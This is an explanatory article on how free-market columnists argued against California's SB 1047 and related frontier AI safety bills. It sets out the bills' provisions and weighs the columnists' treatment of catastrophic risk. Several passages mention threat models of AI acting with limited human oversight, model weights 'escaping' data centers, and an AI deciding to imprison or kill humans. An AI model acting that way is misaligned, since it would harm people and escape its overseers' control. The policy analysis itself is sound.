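# Free-market columnists against frontier AI safety bills, 2023 to 2025

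## The bills and the writers who opposed them

Between 2023 and 2025, lawmakers in California and New York proposed laws that would place safety duties on developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The most fiercely debated was California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Two weaker laws came out of the same debate, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York.

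Free-market columnists, meaning opinion writers in right-leaning or libertarian outlets who argue for limited regulation, were among the steadiest opponents of these bills. They published in Reason, the Wall Street Journal's opinion pages, City Journal, The Dispatch, the Orange County Register and similar outlets, and many also worked for think tanks. Their views on catastrophic risk, the danger that AI will help to cause mass deaths or damage on a comparable scale, are harder to determine than their views on regulation. A columnist could call the danger fiction, call it unproven, or accept it and argue that the bill was a poor response. Checking what they wrote about SB 1047 also requires knowing which version they were writing about, because the legislature rewrote the bill several times in under seven months.

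### How lawmakers picked out the models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify keeps changing, so the term is hard to define in a statute. *California Senate Bill 294*, by the law firm Akin, notes that Wiener's first legislative outline did not define it, and cites a definition from an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which covers large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and can do a wide variety of tasks. A developer could not tell from that definition whether the law would apply to its next project.

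Senator Scott Wiener published the outline, SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2023. It was an intent bill. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, explained that such a bill cannot move through the normal process at that stage of the year, and that lawmakers use it to collect reactions before they write the full text. The framework would require developers to test their most advanced models for safety risks and tell the state how they planned to respond to any they found. Developers would also face strong liability for foreseeable damage. Cloud companies would have to know who their largest customers were, and the state would build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small firms. Most of these provisions reappeared in SB 1047.

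SB 294 contained no numerical threshold, but it already used computing power as the trigger. Engineers train a model by exposing it to data and adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. They measure the computing power this takes, or compute, in arithmetic operations. Wiener's office argued that a huge increase in hardware lay behind the recent advances. It said the compute used for the largest systems had doubled about every 3.4 months for much of a decade, and the cost of the leading models had risen from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute is also practical for lawmakers because a developer knows roughly how many operations it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists.

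SB 1047 set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, this was about ten times the compute used to train any existing model, so the bill targeted future models. The committee acknowledged that the measure was rough, since a model trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's comparable threshold, might one day be dangerous, while models at 10^26 might prove harmless. Its remedy was to let a state agency update the threshold from 2027.

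To fall under the bill as a "covered model," a model had to exceed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, which kept most startups out. In a letter to the legislature published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a group made up mostly of think-tank staff pointed out that compute gets cheaper fast. One company could therefore come under the law for good, while a rival that trained a similar model six months later for less money escaped it. The Assembly committee conceded much of this, noting that the agency would have no power over the dollar figure and that the legislature might have to change it if dangerous models became cheap to train.

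### What SB 1047 required

The duties in the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), all refer back to one defined term, "critical harm". It means any of the following, where a covered model or a derivative of one causes the harm or "materially enables" it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
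- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where its conduct results in death, great bodily injury or loss of property and would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
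- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The definition excludes harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer would not have been in breach if its chatbot had repeated a library book's description of a poison. The definition also excludes harm from other software built around a model if the model did not materially contribute. Deepfakes, biased hiring tools and everyday fraud fall far below the definition's threshold.

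A derivative is a copy of a covered model, a modified version of it, or a combination of it with other software. Many developers build on other people's models by fine-tuning them, or training them further on additional data. Under the final text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties that came with it. Otherwise, responsibility could stay with the original developer. Supporters of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, objected to this. The columns usually call such models "open source".

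Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could carry out a full shutdown, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for the risk of critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modifications, and when the company would shut the model down. The developer had to name senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol, review it every year, publish a redacted copy, and give the state attorney general the full copy on request. "Full shutdown" meant stopping the training run, the model, and any derivatives the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

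Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Reasonable care, an old standard from negligence law, means taking the precautions that a sensible person in the same position would take. The bill required courts to consider the quality of the protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks, though none of these was conclusive. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

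Other duties would last as long as the model was in use. Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the audit. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would sign an annual statement of compliance. A developer would have 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, meaning an event, such as the theft of model weights, that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Companies could not stop employees from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or punish them for it. That protection would also cover contractors and unpaid advisers, and reports about models too small to fall under the bill's other rules.

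The attorney general could sue. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the compute used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those limits would be about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and punitive damages and issue injunctions. Cloud operators had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and faced much smaller fines if they did not. Under a final clause, the law did not apply where federal law preempted it.

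### Versions and votes

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, dates that vote to May 21, 2024. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to Kris Yotam's wiki entry of the same name. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

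The text changed considerably in between. The February 7 version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), centered on a "positive safety determination", a developer's finding before training that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of the model having a "hazardous capability". By June the bill called this a "limited duty exemption", and the Assembly committee removed it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists one more amended version, dated July 3, before the legislature made its last substantial changes in August. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an overview for the Carnegie Endowment, identified the August changes that supporters of a stronger bill regretted most. Lawmakers dropped the criminal penalties for perjury, narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, and replaced "reasonable assurance"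 with "reasonable care".

| | February 2024, as introduced | June 2024, Assembly committee text | August 2024, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or similar capability; no dollar figure | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same as June |
| Fine-tuned model becomes a new covered model | No threshold | From 3×10^25 operations | From 3×10^25 operations and above $10 million |
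| Core standard | Exclude hazardous capabilities, or train and release under safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Certification | Safety determination under penalty of perjury | Compliance certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | Mandatory from 2028 | Mandatory every year from 2026 |
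| Full shutdown | All copies and derivatives in a person's custody, control or possession | Excludes derivatives outside the developer's control | Only what the developer controls |
| State body | New Frontier Model Division | Same division, under a five-member board | Nine-member board; no division |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of development cost excluding labor | Same as February | 10%, then 30%, of compute cost, and only after harm or imminent threat |

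Several well-known objections apply to only one column of this table. The think-tank letter's first objection was to the limited duty exemption. ALEC Action (2024), one of the signers, dates the letter to June 14. The committee's proposal to delete the exemption came up for hearing on June 18, so that objection was out of date within days, though the letter's points about cost and open-source models still applied.

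Dean Ball, one of the bill's most persistent critics, described the early text in an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published in April as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (Ball, 2024). He wrote that the bill's basic mechanism was to make developers guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. The bill did include a perjury clause, but it required a good deal less of developers than Ball suggested. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that spring that a developer had only to determine whether it could make the safety finding. Developers that could not, which the committee expected to be most of them, could still train and release their models under safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. Ball also wrote of models causing "tens of millions in damage", but the bill's figure was $500 million.

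By September, opponents were instead understating the legal risk to AI firms. Steven Greenhut, a columnist for the Orange County Register, credited lawmakers with removing provisions that could expose the firms to criminal charges and to lawsuits by the attorney general. Lawmakers had removed the criminal provisions, but the bill on Newsom's desk still allowed the attorney general to sue.

### The columnists and their employers

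Greenhut works for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government. His September 2024 column appeared first in the Register and then in Reason, the libertarian magazine, as *California Lawmakers Think They Can Outsmart AI*. On August 27, R Street and seven other groups, including the technology trade associations NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, had sent the governor a letter asking him to veto the bill. R Street posted the letter as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). Greenhut quoted it at length and disclosed, in the sentence introducing it, that his employer was one of the senders. The version of the column on R Street's site, *Lawmakers think they are smart enough to control AI*, includes the same disclosure. After the veto, he congratulated the governor in *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, published in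 the American Spectator, a conservative magazine.

Adam Thierer, who also writes for City Journal, had signed the June letter as a resident senior fellow at R Street. His fellow signers came from the Abundance Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Center for Data Innovation and several similar organizations. They mainly objected that the bill would write into law the precautionary principle, the view that a technology should stay restricted until someone shows it to be acceptably safe. Free-market writers on technology generally defend the opposite default, permissionless innovation, under which people may experiment freely unless a critic can point to a concrete and serious harm. R Street staff signed two appeals against SB 1047, one to the legislature and one to the governor.

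Will Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, wrote for The Dispatch, a center-right magazine. He had followed the bill since May. In Rinehart (2024), *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, he mentioned an earlier piece that grew out of conversations with people campaigning for the bill, and so showed more familiarity with the other side than most of the bill's critics did. AEI also put the article on its own site, but the institute's name is on neither letter. In his own column, Greenhut quoted Rinehart as an authority and named AEI.

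Ball wrote mainly in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and for Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics. By October 2024 he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, according to *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a Lawfare podcast about the veto (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). Mercatus signed neither letter. Ball had opposed SB 1047 from the night its text came out, when he stayed up until one in the morning to read it and write a post called "California's Effort to Strangle AI". His August post in Hyperdimensional, *SB 1047 is Amended*, goes through the new version provision by provision. In it he called the amendments proposed by the AI company Anthropic sensible and said he had hoped for a workable compromise.

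Brian Chau had the most direct stake of the five. He was executive director of Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group opposed to restrictive AI regulation, so arguing against bills like this one was his job. Reason gives that title on the author page that lists his *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Readers who checked the page would know whom he worked for, though they would learn less from a job title than from Greenhut's plain statement that his employer had asked for a veto. The Alliance is also missing from both letters.

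Whether these employers lobbied depends on how lobbying is defined. R Street did in the everyday sense, since it publicly petitioned the governor. The Assembly committee's June analysis lists the organizations that had registered opposition by then, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the California Land Title Association, and two of R Street's later co-signers, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. R Street, AEI, Mercatus and Alliance for the Future are not on the list.

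### The other opponents

The companies and investors had money at risk. OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill (Ghaffary 2024). Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent Wiener a 14-page letter in August. According to a summary in Pirate Wires (2024), he argued that the bill was "troublingly vague" and favored closed models over open ones. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic would have come under the same duties, but it gave the bill measured support after lawmakers adopted some of its amendments.

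Some academics also opposed the bill. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to it, counted Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng of Stanford and Ion Stoica of Berkeley as allies. Li's objections were about research and open models, and Kohler adds that she was reportedly developing her own AI startup.

The bill's Democratic opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Lofgren wrote to Wiener on August 7 in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Like several of the columnists, she thought the bill addressed hypothetical dangers, but she wanted legislators to address demonstrable ones instead. Kohler reports that her examples were misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Few free-market columnists would have supported that agenda, because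 it meant more regulation of AI. The two camps still borrowed from each other. When R Street and its partners told Newsom that developers cannot control what users do with their products, they quoted a letter from eight of California's own members of Congress as support.

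## What the columnists said about catastrophic risk

Few of the columnists who opposed SB 1047 gave odds on an AI catastrophe. They called the danger theoretical, hypothetical or speculative without explaining what they meant. The bill's opponents in Congress did the same. Lawrence Lessig (2024), a Harvard law professor who supported the bill, complained in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* that he could not tell what they meant by "hypothetical". Some people think severe AI risks are unavoidable, he wrote, some think they are imaginable but impossible, like time travel, and most speak in probabilities, such as "a 10 percent chance in 10 years".

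### Three meanings of "speculative"

Calling a harm speculative can mean that no real sequence of events leads to it. Showing a workable route to the harm is enough to refute that claim, even if no disaster has happened. For instance, a controlled test might show a model guiding a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. If the claim is true, however, the bill is unnecessary. Lessig conceded that anyone certain the harms could never happen had no reason to want it.

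The word can also mean that nobody has seen the harm happen yet. That is true until the first case occurs, but it describes only the past. To draw a conclusion about legislation from it, a writer needs a further premise, such as that lawmakers should act only on harms that have already occurred.

It can also mean that the harm is possible but the evidence for it is too thin to justify a law. People can hold this view and still take the danger seriously. SB 1047's definition of critical harm started at $500 million of damage for cyberattacks and for models acting with little oversight. If a law cut the chance of a $500 million event by one percentage point, the expected saving would be $5 million, and critics could ask whether compliance would cost more. Better evidence about the probability, or evidence that the law was cheap, could refute them.

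Several columns dismissed a harm as fiction because no one had observed it, though a lack of observations does not show that a harm is fictional. Steven Greenhut's column is the clearest example.

### Greenhut's column and the R Street letter

In the Reason version of his September 2024 column, Greenhut introduces SB 1047 as the legislature's effort to take control of AI "before, as in the movie 'Terminator,' AI gains self-awareness". He recalls Arnold Schwarzenegger visiting the Orange County Register during a break from filming the 2003 sequel, and remarks that Hollywood is usually no model for Sacramento. He then asks whether readers really expect lawmakers to protect them from "unforeseen 'critical harms'" in a technology of almost unknowable complexity.

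Greenhut next quotes the letter that R Street and its partners had sent to Governor Newsom. The letter cites the bill's language on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and says "These harms are theoretical", on the grounds that there are "no real-world examples" of third parties misusing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, to cause mass casualties. In his next sentence, Greenhut writes that lawmakers think they can stop "some fictional catastrophe they've seen in a dystopian movie".

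Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody has used a foundation model to cause a mass-casualty event.
2. The harms in the bill are therefore theoretical.
3. The catastrophe is therefore fictional, and lawmakers got the idea from the movies.

Supporters of the bill agreed that no catastrophic harm had occurred, and Lessig wrote that no one was claiming it had. Such harm is "theoretical" if the word means only "not yet observed". It does not follow that the harm is fictional, since no city had suffered a nuclear attack as of July 1945, and two did the next month.

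The argument could be repaired by adding the premise that if AI models were able to cause such harm, they would have done so by now. That premise fails for SB 1047 because the bill did not cover the models then in use. The same month, Rinehart put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2×10^25 operations and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5×10^25, against a threshold of 10^26. The Assembly committee said the threshold was ten times anything yet trained, while Rinehart's estimate put Gemini Ultra at about half the threshold, but on either account no existing model had crossed it. The smaller models' clean record would have looked much the same whether or not larger ones were going to be dangerous, so it was little evidence either way. A trend in test results would have been more informative, but Greenhut cited none.

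The letter's claim was also narrower than the bill, since it concerned only mass casualties and third parties. The bill also covered costly cyberattacks that killed no one, and serious harm by a model acting with little human oversight. The provision on oversight came closest to "Terminator", but it did not mention self-awareness.

After the veto, Greenhut quoted more of the letter in the American Spectator. In that passage, the signers contrast the theoretical harms with the damage to California's innovation economy, which they call "all too real". But the bill had never taken effect, so the compliance costs and regulatory uncertainty were also forecasts, though perhaps good ones. If a forecast of economic damage counts as evidence against a bill, the signers needed a reason to dismiss a forecast of physical damage other than its being theoretical.

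Greenhut's column also contains a tension. His larger complaint, about who should write the rules, was that politicians lack the humility to admit what they do not understand. He called AI models among the most complex and fastest-moving technologies in existence. If he is right, an outsider can hardly be sure that a catastrophe involving them is fictional. His modesty about the technology fits much better with Rinehart's milder remark, which he quoted approvingly near the end, that the threat is a "highly contested" assumption.

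Greenhut's only assessment of the danger in his own voice is that it is "fictional," which goes well beyond what his employer's letter said. The Schwarzenegger anecdote is a joke in a newspaper column, so it doesn't show what he would say in a more formal discussion.

### Robots and doomsayers

The Spectator article repeats the assessment in slightly softer words. Greenhut called the lawmakers' effort to stop a catastrophic event "rather far-fetched" and wanted rules for likely problems instead of "neurotic fears from science fiction". He cited Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, who had said that the real risks of AI were deepfakes, unlimited government surveillance and manipulation of public opinion by hostile foreign powers, not "an army of robots with red laser eyes". Greenhut also cited an editorial by the Southern California News Group, which owns the Register,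 as saying that the other AI bills Newsom had signed dealt with actual problems, not imaginary ones. This time he attributed the veto letter to "prominent tech groups" and did not mention that his employer was one of them, although the article identifies him as an R Street fellow.

Obernolte's contrast between robot armies and deepfakes leaves out most of what SB 1047 was about. The bill raised the question of whether AI would make it easier to cause familiar kinds of disaster that governments already spend money to prevent, such as the release of an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid. Greenhut did allow that AI poses "some obvious and reasonable concerns", but he separated ordinary harms from catastrophic ones and treated the catastrophic ones as movie plots.

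Dean Ball had used the same image more precisely five months earlier. In his April email to Marginal Revolution, he said the bill had been written to satisfy a small group of people who thought the spread of AI threatened humanity's existence. He called its references to models that break the law on their own and to model weights that "escape" from data centers "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law", but he did not apply the phrase to weapons. After working in the White House, where he helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the use of AI in bioweapon research was "a real threat model, obviously", and that he thought some form of superintelligence was very likely within twenty years. He remained skeptical of regulation, on the grounds that it should wait for evidence of harm. Ball may have changed his mind about the danger between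 the two statements, but they are also consistent, since a person can find rogue software implausible and an AI-assisted terrorist entirely plausible. SB 1047 covered both risks, and readers who saw only the "science fiction" line would have missed the distinction.

Other pieces described the bill's supporters without discussing the danger itself. The headline of Brian Chau's column in Reason called SB 1047 a "doomsday-driven" bill, and the summary beneath it warned of nationwide unintended consequences. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* traced several proposed bills to "a powerful faction of doomsayers" within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar given. Similar language continued after SB 1047 failed. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, from 2025, described the European model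 that states were copying as "based on fear of the unseen". The American Spectator's *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now* used Adam Thierer's phrase "fear-based" to describe the Biden administration's approach.

These descriptions may be accurate. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, did help shape SB 1047, as James Broughel wrote in Forbes while the bill was on its way to the Assembly. But a bill's origins don't show whether the danger is real, and people who fear the end of the world can still be right about the risk to a power grid. A columnist who calls a bill "doomsday-driven" could consider the danger "speculative" in any of the three senses, or could consider it serious and the bill a bad response to it.

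Talk of doomsday also made the stakes seem higher. Broughel described SB 1047 as a response to "potential existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival. Lessig replied that such risks were not the bill's direct concern. The bill would have required developers to guard against events far smaller than extinction, so a columnist who refuted the extinction scenario would still have to address the risk of a $500 million cyberattack.

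### Columns that questioned the evidence

Rinehart's September 2024 article for The Dispatch is the most careful of the pieces on SB 1047 itself. He wrote that the bill rested on the premise that advanced models will pose a threat, which "remains highly contested", and that experts had not reached a consensus on the safety protocols it required. He did not call the danger fictional, and he thought Washington should regulate the models if they were as dangerous as some people claimed. He would have had little reason to say this if he believed the danger was imaginary.

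Rinehart also reproduced a calculation, which hardly any of the other columns did. Lawyers sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand: a person must take a precaution if it costs less than the expected damage it would prevent, which is the probability of the accident times the size of the loss. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten applied this to AI. If the loss is $100 trillion, roughly the value of the world economy, and the probability is 10 percent, any precaution costing up to $10 trillion would be legally reasonable. Rinehart agreed that this was absurd and said such absurdity follows from writing these ideas into law.

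The calculation needs an adjustment because P is the probability of the accident that a precaution would prevent, and hardly any single precaution would remove the whole risk. A precaution that lowered the chance from 10 percent to 9.99 percent would still justify spending $10 billion. The commenter also acknowledged that no court would ever hear a case about the end of the world, and that real lawsuits would concern smaller events. But the figure is so large almost entirely because of the 10 percent estimate, which Rinehart considered contested. Reasonable care is affordable if the true probability is tiny, but heavy spending on precautions is not absurd if it is near 10 percent. Rinehart did not offer an estimate of the probability.

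R Street Institute's *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*, which discussed an earlier version of the bill, focused less on the size of the risk than on who had to prove it. It objected to a philosophy that treated new models "as dangerous until certified otherwise". Someone with no opinion about the odds could coherently hold this position, because whoever carries the burden of proof will usually lose when evidence is scarce. But like Ball's account of the early text, R Street's description overstated what the bill required.

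City Journal addressed the evidence directly in an article criticizing the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose 2025 scenario had superhuman AI arriving within a few years. The article argued that researchers in any field solve the easier problems first, so progress slows as only the hardest remain. It said that AI might already have passed that point, citing preliminary evidence, though it added that progress had not "hit a wall". Events have since gone against this argument. AI kept improving quickly, and by September 2026 the heads of the leading American laboratories were themselves asking for a slower pace.

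The clearest demand for evidence came after the period of the bills, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two longtime advocates of halting advanced AI research. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Chilson, 2026) argued that the book made an extraordinary claim, which required extraordinary evidence, but offered a "daisy chain" of thought experiments instead. That standard is fair for a book that claims near-certainty about human extinction, but it would be a strange one for SB 1047, which asked developers to look for a much less extraordinary kind of harm. Chilson's headline also claimed more than the review's opening argument could support, since superintelligent AI could still kill people even if Yudkowsky and Soares have not proved that it will. Greenhut's column also treated an unproven claim as a false one.

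Some opponents objected to the remedy without disputing the danger. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart's employer, welcomed Newsom's veto, but in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) he also called the debate over the bill an encouraging sign that policymakers were waking up to AI's "profound implications". He wanted the next round to rest on research and carefully weighed tradeoffs. A year later, *NY's AI laws won’t work. We need a national framework* criticized New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 for addressing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks instead of leaving them to Congress.

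### The Journal, National Review and The Economist

Little can be established about what the Wall Street Journal's opinion pages or National Review said about catastrophic risk in these years, so assigning either publication to one of the three meanings would be a guess. The Journal's opinion pages are closed to non-subscribers, and secondhand summaries are a poor guide to how a writer handled risk. For example, a summary of Greenhut's column that kept only the R Street quotation would miss that he went on to call the catastrophe fictional.

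The same caution applies to The Economist, a British weekly outside the American right, which opposed SB 1047 in an August 2024 editorial. According to a supporter of the bill who thought the editorial was bad, it called belief in the possibility of catastrophic harm "quasi-religious" and asked for rules against mundane harms instead. If that account is fair, The Economist's position was close to Greenhut's, because it attributed the fear to something other than evidence and turned to smaller problems. It was also close to that of Zoe Lofgren and the other congressional Democrats who preferred to focus on "demonstrable" risks, so the dismissal of catastrophic risk was not limited to people with free-market convictions.

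### What supporters of the bill replied

Lessig responded to the lack of precedent by arguing that preventing a harm means acting before it happens. He pointed out that there was also little scientific evidence of mass casualties from bioengineering, and asked whether that was a reason not to regulate it. He answered the complaint that the bill ignored everyday harms by saying that nobody should reject a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods.

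The reply refutes the claim that a harm must be fictional if it has never occurred, but it is less effective against the objection that the evidence is too weak. People can imagine an unlimited number of unprecedented disasters, and no legislature can act on all of them, so supporters also needed a reason to take this one seriously. Lessig's reason was that every company likely to train a covered model, including those fighting the bill, believed or said it believed that its most powerful systems might pose such risks before long. Companies can exaggerate the power of their products, and such statements are weaker evidence than test results, but these companies had little to gain from making them while a liability bill was pending.

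More specific evidence was available by then. Anthropic told Newsom in an August 2024 letter that its work with biodefense and cybersecurity experts showed a trend toward serious misuse, "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years". Critics could have challenged the forecast's methods or the motives of Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the subject, but Greenhut's column the following month did neither.

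Supporters of SB 1047 also objected to comparisons with science fiction films. *California must not fall for tech industry’s false choices on AI safety*, an opinion piece in the Santa Monica Daily Press, named bioweapons and crashed infrastructure and said, "These aren't science fiction scenarios." That is a fair description of the bill's text, which listed specific weapons, targets and a dollar figure. The text doesn't establish whether AI would ever cause such events, and on that question the piece mainly cited scientists who supported its position.

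The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, listed among the bill's supporters Stuart Russell as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind modern AI. Bengio's Fortune article, *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), answered the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li by name, praised her scientific work, and called the bill a "light touch and measured first step". The Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024) also gave weight to the growing number of AI researchers sounding the alarm.

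Greenhut's September column does not mention any of them. The people it names include H. L. Mencken, Napoleon, John F. Kennedy and Schwarzenegger, and the only authority it quotes on AI is Rinehart, an economist. The Spectator article adds Thierer and Obernolte. Rinehart did better. He named two of the bill's most influential defenders, the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, neither of whom is an AI scientist. He said he held both in high regard and quoted them before disagreeing. But he disagreed about law, arguing that they were naive about how agencies stretch their powers, and did not address their reasons for fearing advanced AI. City Journal and Chilson did address the arguments about risk, though both chose opponents whose predictions were far more dramatic than anything in SB 1047.

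Rinehart's phrase "highly contested" was accurate, but not all of the people usually cited as proof of the dispute disagreed about the danger. Li's main objections concerned academic research and open models. A scientist can think the bill would damage open-source development and still think a future model might help someone build a weapon, so columnists needed to quote experts on the risk itself to show that experts disputed it.

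### Reason in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, two years after the veto, researchers at Anthropic said publicly that a superintelligent AI might destroy humanity. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing AI development through outside evaluators and international coordination. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all said they agreed.

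Reason responded with two articles within three days. Tosin Akintola, in Reason on September 14, called Amodei's hopes for cooperation with authoritarian governments naive and focused on whether the plan could work. Akintola argued that China might train models in secret, as Amodei had acknowledged, and that evaluators placed inside companies would struggle to stay neutral if they answered to a politicized federal government. Lawmakers might also use the executives' support to take far more power than the executives intended. Akintola's examples included the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security slow or shut down powerful systems. The headline suggested that the companies "could just slow down themselves". This overlooks the reason for coordination, which is that a company slowing down alone gives its lead to the others. The subheading noted that Anthropic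 was preparing to go public, hinting at commercial motives. Such motives are a reason to examine the proposed remedy closely, but they are weak evidence of how likely the danger is.

John Stossel wrote in Reason on September 16 that AI might decide humans are in the way and imprison or kill them: "Not likely, say AI specialists, but possible." This was a real concession compared with 2024, when a different writer in the same magazine had used the words "fictional catastrophe". Stossel then quoted the author Alex Epstein, who compared AI's critics to opponents of fossil fuels and said they "totally exaggerate the hazards". The hazards Stossel went on to discuss were data centers' use of water and electricity, and lost jobs. He put the water at 0.04 percent of American use in 2024, but gave no figure for the chance of catastrophe. "Not likely" could describe a one-in-ten chance, and the column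 did not mention that a senior researcher at the company it was criticizing had put the risk of human extinction higher than that the week before.

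## Whether to legislate before the harm has occurred

A legislator who accepts that AI might one day help cause a disaster still has to decide when to act. Most of the free-market columnists wanted lawmakers to wait for evidence of harm and deal with problems as they appeared. This preference rested on a general theory of technology policy that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had spent years developing.

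### Two defaults for new technology

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) contrasts the precautionary principle with permissionless innovation, which differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. The precautionary principle requires developers to show that an innovation will not cause harm, while permissionless innovation requires anyone who wants to stop it to make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm.

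Thierer took much of his case for experiment from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1988 that people find out what is safe by trial and error. In Wildavsky's view, a society that will not tolerate errors has to give up the trials too, and so keeps old hazards that the new technology might have reduced. Reason's May 2024 column *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* gave new medicines and self-driving cars as examples of what AI could contribute.

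The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger forms. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay by Thierer published by the Technology Liberation Front, quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the idea they share, that regulators should guard against potential harms even if nobody knows how or whether they will occur. A government can follow that idea without making inventors prove that their products are harmless. The classic version, from a 1998 conference at the Wingspread center in Wisconsin, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Thierer's definition does the same.

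Thierer also allows exceptions, accepting in his book that governments restrict uranium and bazookas. In a table, he lists the conditions under which precaution might make sense: the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The 2022 essay puts "killer robots" in that category. SB 1047's "critical harm" was tangible and catastrophic by definition, and irreversible wherever people died. Under Thierer's test, the remaining questions about the bill are therefore how probable the harm was and how soon it might come.

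He did not make clear how many of the conditions a harm must meet. The 2022 essay joins them with "or", in which case mass casualties alone would qualify. If a harm must meet all of them, the test would exclude a disaster with a 1 percent chance each year of killing a million people, because it is not "highly probable", even though it would cause an average of 10,000 deaths a year.

### Was SB 1047 precautionary?

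The Reason column opened with a Hawaii bill that adopted the precautionary principle by name. The bill would have required "affirmative proof of safety" from AI developers and allowed regulation even where the evidence was speculative. The column then turned to SB 1047, which Thierer had singled out as especially bad because it would create a Frontier Model Division with sweeping powers. He wanted a system that treated algorithms as "innocent until proven guilty" and relied on actual evidence of harm.

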